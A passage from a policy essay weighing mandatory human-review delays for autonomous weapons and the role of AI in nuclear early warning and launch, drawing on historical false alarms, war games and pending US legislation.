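The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. He wasn't in the gun battle and hadn't received the same report that the aircraft was descending. A second opinion from somebody outside the fight might therefore have worked better than more time for the people in it. This supports the second-source requirement, although Beyer's exemption for defence would probably have covered the *Vincennes*.

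### What five seconds could cost in a fight

Military planners describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When one side completes the cycle faster, its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that if China or Russia fields systems that attack at machine speed, a five-second minimum will put American forces at a disadvantage.

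If two autonomous systems meet at close range and each needs two seconds to find, aim at and fire on a target, the five-second minimum would raise the American system's time to seven seconds. Its rival could fire three times in that period. The American system would probably not survive long enough to fire, and no improvement in the operator's judgment would make up for that.

If the target is a parked radar truck and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a five-second pause adds less than 1 percent to the time and is very unlikely to let the truck escape. The objection is therefore decisive for some fights and almost irrelevant to others, a difference that averages across all military operations would hide.

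A similarly rough estimate of the benefits, using invented figures, starts with 1,000 recommendations to attack, 50 of them wrong. If the extra time lets operators stop 10 percent of the wrong ones, it prevents five mistaken attacks. If the delay also lets 1 percent of the 950 real targets escape, the military loses nine or ten of them. The pause is then worthwhile if a mistaken attack does more than about twice as much harm as a lost target. If 20 percent of the real targets escape, the military loses 190, and a mistaken attack would have to do more than 38 times as much harm. Of these figures, the share of errors that operators would catch in five seconds most needs testing.

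The proposal's supporters point out that American forces already operate with short delays. Some units receive data late because they have little computing power near the fighting. Aegis takes only seconds between detecting a target and engaging it, and supervisors can still intervene. These examples suggest that forces can tolerate delays of a few seconds, but another five could still do harm because they would add to the existing delay.

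### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that act together, often to present more targets than the defender can handle. If 100 drones attack a base, an operator who spends five seconds on each needs more than eight minutes, and most of the drones would arrive before the operator finished. One reply is that attack drones are incoming munitions, so the exemption for defence should cover them.

That reply is weaker for a drone that only watches. The drone may be directing artillery towards the base, but it isn't about to hit anything itself, and it might count as a platform under the five-second proposal. A law would have to specify which drones it covered, and an operator might not be able to tell those drones from others.

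For an attacking swarm, the HALO Act would let a person approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapons to divide the tanks among themselves. Approving a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, would not be enough. One careful decision could cover twenty vehicles in a known place. This saves a lot of time, but the person hasn't looked at each vehicle, so the weapons might also target a bus that has joined the column.

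### When the enemy cuts the link

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their operators. A drone that needs last-moment approval may lose its connection before receiving it. Drone makers have responded with fibre-optic cables that unwind behind the drone, and with software that follows a target after the operator has chosen it. The cables keep the operator connected, but they add weight and limit range.

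Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that can't act alone may be useless once the enemy jams it. The group observes that autonomy is also most dangerous then, because nobody can call the drone back. Enemies can exploit this by fooling the drone's image-recognition software. Researchers have made such software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on the sign, and an army could try similar tricks with its own vehicles or with civilian ones.

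When an unmanned weapon has lost contact with its operator, a five-second window doesn't help because the operator can't use it. The military would have to obtain a waiver or keep the weapon from attacking. The HALO Act handles this better, as it would let the weapon keep pursuing a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but not choose a new one. The pause would happen before contact was lost, while the operator could still use it.

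Under the proposed rule, a drone sent behind enemy lines to look for missile launchers would have to ignore any launcher that its operator hadn't already selected. An army without the rule could destroy that launcher. A better-designed pause wouldn't remove this trade-off between control and effectiveness, and people who expect a war for national survival may reasonably choose differently from people who expect a limited campaign.

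Waivers would allow commanders to decide case by case whether the minimum should apply, but they could also defeat the rule. If commanders routinely waived the minimum wherever they expected jamming, the exception might cover much of a modern battlefield. Notifying Congress of each waiver would give members a chance to object, but the notice might not include how many attacks the waiver covered, which members would need to know to judge whether the exception had become normal.

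### Accidental escalation

Rapid automated responses can also start or widen a war that neither side wants. An American drone could mistake a Chinese patrol aircraft for an attacker and fire, and China's systems could fire back before anyone in Washington or Beijing knew what had happened, even if each machine worked as programmed. A delay would give one government a chance to notice the first mistake and use a hotline while the escalation could still be stopped.

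Some evidence for this comes from a war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the United States, China and other countries had widely adopted autonomous systems. RAND's report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), found that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players were imagining future technology and faced no real danger, and a single game can't establish how often such escalation would happen. But it does show that informed people, making choices that seemed sensible to them, could set up forces that reacted too fast for them to manage.

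A five-second pause might let an operator stop a mistaken first shot, but governments would need minutes or hours to explain the mistake to each other. To gain that time, commanders would have to keep autonomous weapons further from a rival's forces or forbid them to return fire without approval. Either measure may expose their own troops to greater risk.

### Making only the last step wait

Most steps in an attack can be reversed until the weapon hits. After a drone has taken off, flown towards a suspected launcher and pointed its camera at it, the operator can still bring it home. If the drone takes these steps immediately and waits only before its final dive, the operator can use the whole flight to check the target. Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons expert quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the related argument that a person could keep control of choosing targets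 without adding much delay, because weapons already guide themselves after launch.

A five-second minimum is unnecessarily low for a drone that stays in contact with its operator and takes several minutes to reach its target. A rule could give the operator at least a minute to decide while the drone keeps flying, which might not delay the attack at all. A Patriot missile, by contrast, reaches its target so quickly that deciding to launch it is nearly the same as deciding to destroy the target.

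## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people. *Nuclear Use Authority*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, points out that nobody can recall or abort a missile in flight. The case for a long mandatory pause therefore seems stronger here than anywhere else, but the United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch before an incoming attack can destroy them, which leaves little time to wait during an attack.

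### Half an hour from launch to impact

A long-range missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. The exact American launch procedure is secret, but former officials and analysts, notably the former launch officer Bruce Blair, have published rough estimates of how long each step takes. Some of the steps overlap.

| Step | Published estimates |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rockets | About a minute after launch |
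| Warning officers judge whether the attack is real | About three minutes |
| Radar, a second type of sensor, picks up the missiles | Perhaps ten minutes after launch |
| Officers brief the president in an emergency conference | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president chooses a response | From about five minutes to a little over ten |
| The order goes out and land-based missiles launch | About five minutes |

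Officers want a second type of sensor because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Sunlight can cause a false alarm from a satellite that detects heat, for example, but not from a radar.

If radar confirms the attack after ten minutes and launching a retaliatory strike takes five, at most 15 minutes remain to find the president, explain the options and choose one. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive within 10 to 15 minutes, leaving almost no time for these steps. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

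A mandatory 20-minute wait would prevent the president from launching before the enemy's warheads landed. That might be a good thing. The president would need to launch sooner only to use the land-based missiles before they were destroyed, and American submarines at sea could still retaliate hours later. Supporters of prompt launch reply that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it could destroy 400 land-based missiles on the ground, and that the president might not survive to order the submarines to fire.

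Congress has so far favoured keeping the missiles ready for prompt launch. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 reinforces a ban on lowering their alert level, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The same bill would forbid AI to decide on a launch. A person would therefore make the decision, but would still have to hurry, mainly because of the missiles' alert level.

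### Four alarms that turned out to be false

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and called off the alarm within minutes.

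Early on June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD, which received the sensor data directly, saw no attack, and the numbers on the different screens were inconsistent. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had been inserting false missile counts into routine messages, and it did so again three days later.

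Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet duty officer on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and colleagues studying the satellite's pictures could not see any rockets. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered on the satellite as the heat of rockets.

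The American officers used the delay to consult sensors that did not depend on the faulty display. Nobody made that kind of independent check before the strike on the school in Minab. Petrov relied mostly on his idea of what a real attack would look like. He correctly judged the alarm to be false, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the Americans had planned a small opening strike on the Soviet command system.

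These four cases do not show that people can be trusted to catch false alarms. Even if each had carried a 50 percent risk of nuclear war, there would have been a one in sixteen chance that all four ended safely. The historical record is also skewed toward safe outcomes, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few historians to record it.

Less destructive mistakes leave a fairer record because people survive to investigate them. The *Vincennes* case, described earlier, is one example. Another came on September 1, 1983, the same month as Petrov's decision, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet forces had tracked the plane for more than two hours. The human in the loop, the fighter pilot, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and knew the plane was a civilian type.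 He had time to tell his controllers, but said he did not because they did not ask.

### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend that promise to the early warning that leads to the decision. In 2024 Senator Ed Markey proposed similar wording for the defence authorization act (Congressional Record, 2024).

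Congress instead adopted section 1638, which is narrower. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". An officer who turns a launch key satisfies this principle, even if software produced the warning and recommended the response. The section also mentions opportunities to use AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning itself.

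In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders, but it isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. Russia, which has at least as many nuclear weapons as the United States, took no part.

Several bills in 2026 would go further. In March, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), a statement from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, announced a bill that would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but, as the Arms Control Association notes, would not stop AI from choosing targets. In early December the text still depended on wider negotiations over the defence act.

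Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would ban both. But another section lists AI for nuclear targeting and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official must approve before deployment, which suggests the Pentagon might still be allowed to use it. The bill also requires that the people responsible for such systems have the "practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" them. This is a better standard than requiring only a signature, but a president with six minutes to decide would struggle to meet it.

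Schiff's HALO Act would forbid removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions, which seems to cover early warning. But the Act exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't apply to a satellite network that only detects missiles.

| Text | Launch | Choice of targets | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Requires human action to carry out the president's decision | Sees a role for AI in planning | Sees opportunities for AI |
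| Biden–Xi statement | Human control of the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Senate committee's bill | No decision by AI | No ban | No ban |
| Gillibrand's bill | No AI in carrying out a launch | No AI | No ban, but may need senior approval |
| HALO Act | A human stays in the chain | Covered if critical to informing the president | Possibly exempt |

### Would AI give leaders more time?

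Software that recognised a launch sooner could give the president more time to decide. It might also reduce false alarms by comparing data from many sensors at once. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that leaders would gain much, because somebody would have to check the software's answer.

They give three reasons why the check would take time. A good average record doesn't show that the software is right about a particular alarm. AI can make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would avoid, and an enemy could learn to provoke those mistakes. Officers who want to know why the software reports an attack may get no useful explanation.

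If AI saves s minutes of analysis and checking its answer takes v minutes longer than checking the old system's, then:

Change in the leader's time = s − v

If AI cuts the first assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds and the extra checking takes one minute, the president gains a minute and a half. If the checking takes four minutes instead, the president loses a minute and a half. Officers could shorten the delay by doing some of the checking while others connect the conference call. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements of how long the extra checking takes, so they show that a gain isn't guaranteed, not that AI would leave leaders with less time.

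Nuclear attacks are so rare that it is difficult to make warning software accurate enough to go unchecked. Suppose the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises that to only about 9 percent.

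In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand per day, and about 91 percent of the original system's alarms would then be real. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show why officers need to consider the political situation as well as the sensor data. They also show the danger of a false alarm during a crisis, when officers have good reason to believe it.

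Engineers can't train or test the warning software on real nuclear missile attacks, so they have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations. The false Soviet alarm of 1983 came from sunlight and cloud conditions that the system's designers had apparently not prepared for. AI seems safest as an additional check that can cast doubt on an alarm, provided that officers don't dismiss a real alarm because the AI hasn't detected an attack. A faster assessment doesn't help the president if commanders treat it as a reason to decide sooner.

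### The case for a dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the president's time to decide on a nuclear response is disappearing. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with so little warning that an enemy might kill the president before anyone ordered a response. They proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system that could detect an attack, select a response decided beforehand and direct the nuclear forces to carry it out. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the president if it knew that doing so would not prevent retaliation.

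Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. According to people who worked on it, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If there had been explosions and the high command did not answer, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but apparently chose to keep the officers.

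Perimeter may have made it easier for a leader to wait. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and hold fire, confident that somebody would retaliate if the warning was true. Its sensors detected explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. This is a serious argument for automating part of retaliation.

The Soviet Perimeter system, which was designed to wait for nuclear explosions, supports Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automated American response only if their system would also wait for them. A machine that responded to warnings would have treated the exercise data of 1979 as a real attack unless it had checked the sensors separately, and no one would have had time to phone the radar stations. Even after a real explosion, a response chosen months earlier might be wrong, because the enemy might have fired one missile by mistake and be trying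 to say so.

The United States has other ways to make retaliation certain, including submarines that are hard to find and aircraft that can relay orders if ground command posts are destroyed. A president can also authorise commanders in advance to respond if Washington is destroyed, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. A general might use this authority too early, but could at least notice that an explosion was an accident. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and generally favoured military AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause".

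### One human is not a democracy

Even when machines are kept out of the decision, American policy leaves it to one person. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* describes the president's sole authority over nuclear use, which 13 presidents had held by the time it was published. The secretary of defense and the generals can advise, and officers must confirm that the order comes from the president, but nobody else has to agree to it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

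In Senate testimony, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) explained that much of the command system exists to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. American weapons won't detonate unless they undergo the physical conditions of a real flight, such as the expected changes in altitude, and launch crews have to authenticate their orders. These safeguards can stop a rogue officer, but not a president who has properly identified himself and is making a terrible mistake. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only a few minutes to dispute its legality with the president.

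Sole authority has a democratic origin. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman, an elected civilian, took the decision away from the generals by ordering the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without the president's express permission. In the terms used at the start, the president has traceable authority. But the people affected can't contest a launch or have it corrected, and impeachment afterwards would be weak accountability.

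An incoming attack leaves no time for Congress to meet. Before using nuclear weapons first, the United States would often have hours or days to deliberate, so most reform proposals focus on first use.

Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn suggest the mildest change. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*, they want presidents to consult specified officials in the executive branch and Congress whenever the decision time allows. This avoids a constitutional fight over who controls the armed forces, and someone might talk the president out of launching, but the president could still ignore the advice.

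Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense certify that a first-use order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. That would give two officials the power to stop a launch, though on limited grounds. A president can dismiss either of them but would then have to deal with a deputy, and that delay might help. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter instead suggested requiring the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president can't fire them, and the government already keeps track of where they are.

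A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would prohibit a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Beyond Nuclear International's *Sole control* (2025) argues that the Constitution already requires a declaration of war, since such a strike would be the ultimate act of war. Presidents of both parties have claimed broader powers to use force, and Congress has rarely stopped them.

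A congressional vote would do far more for democratic legitimacy than a second signature, because representatives of the whole country would have to defend the decision in public. But it would also warn the enemy, who might strike first while Congress was debating. Allies who rely on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons could reasonably wonder whether the vote would pass. People who think the United States should never use nuclear weapons first will see this as an advantage, but the South Korean government may not.

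The rules that apply only to first use would not have helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A president who launched because of a false alarm would be starting a nuclear war, but would believe the country was already under attack, and so that no vote or second signature was needed. The exemptions for missile defence have the same weakness, as the Patriot cases showed. If AI takes over more of early warning, its classification of a few points of heat could determine whether the president needs anyone else's approval to launch.
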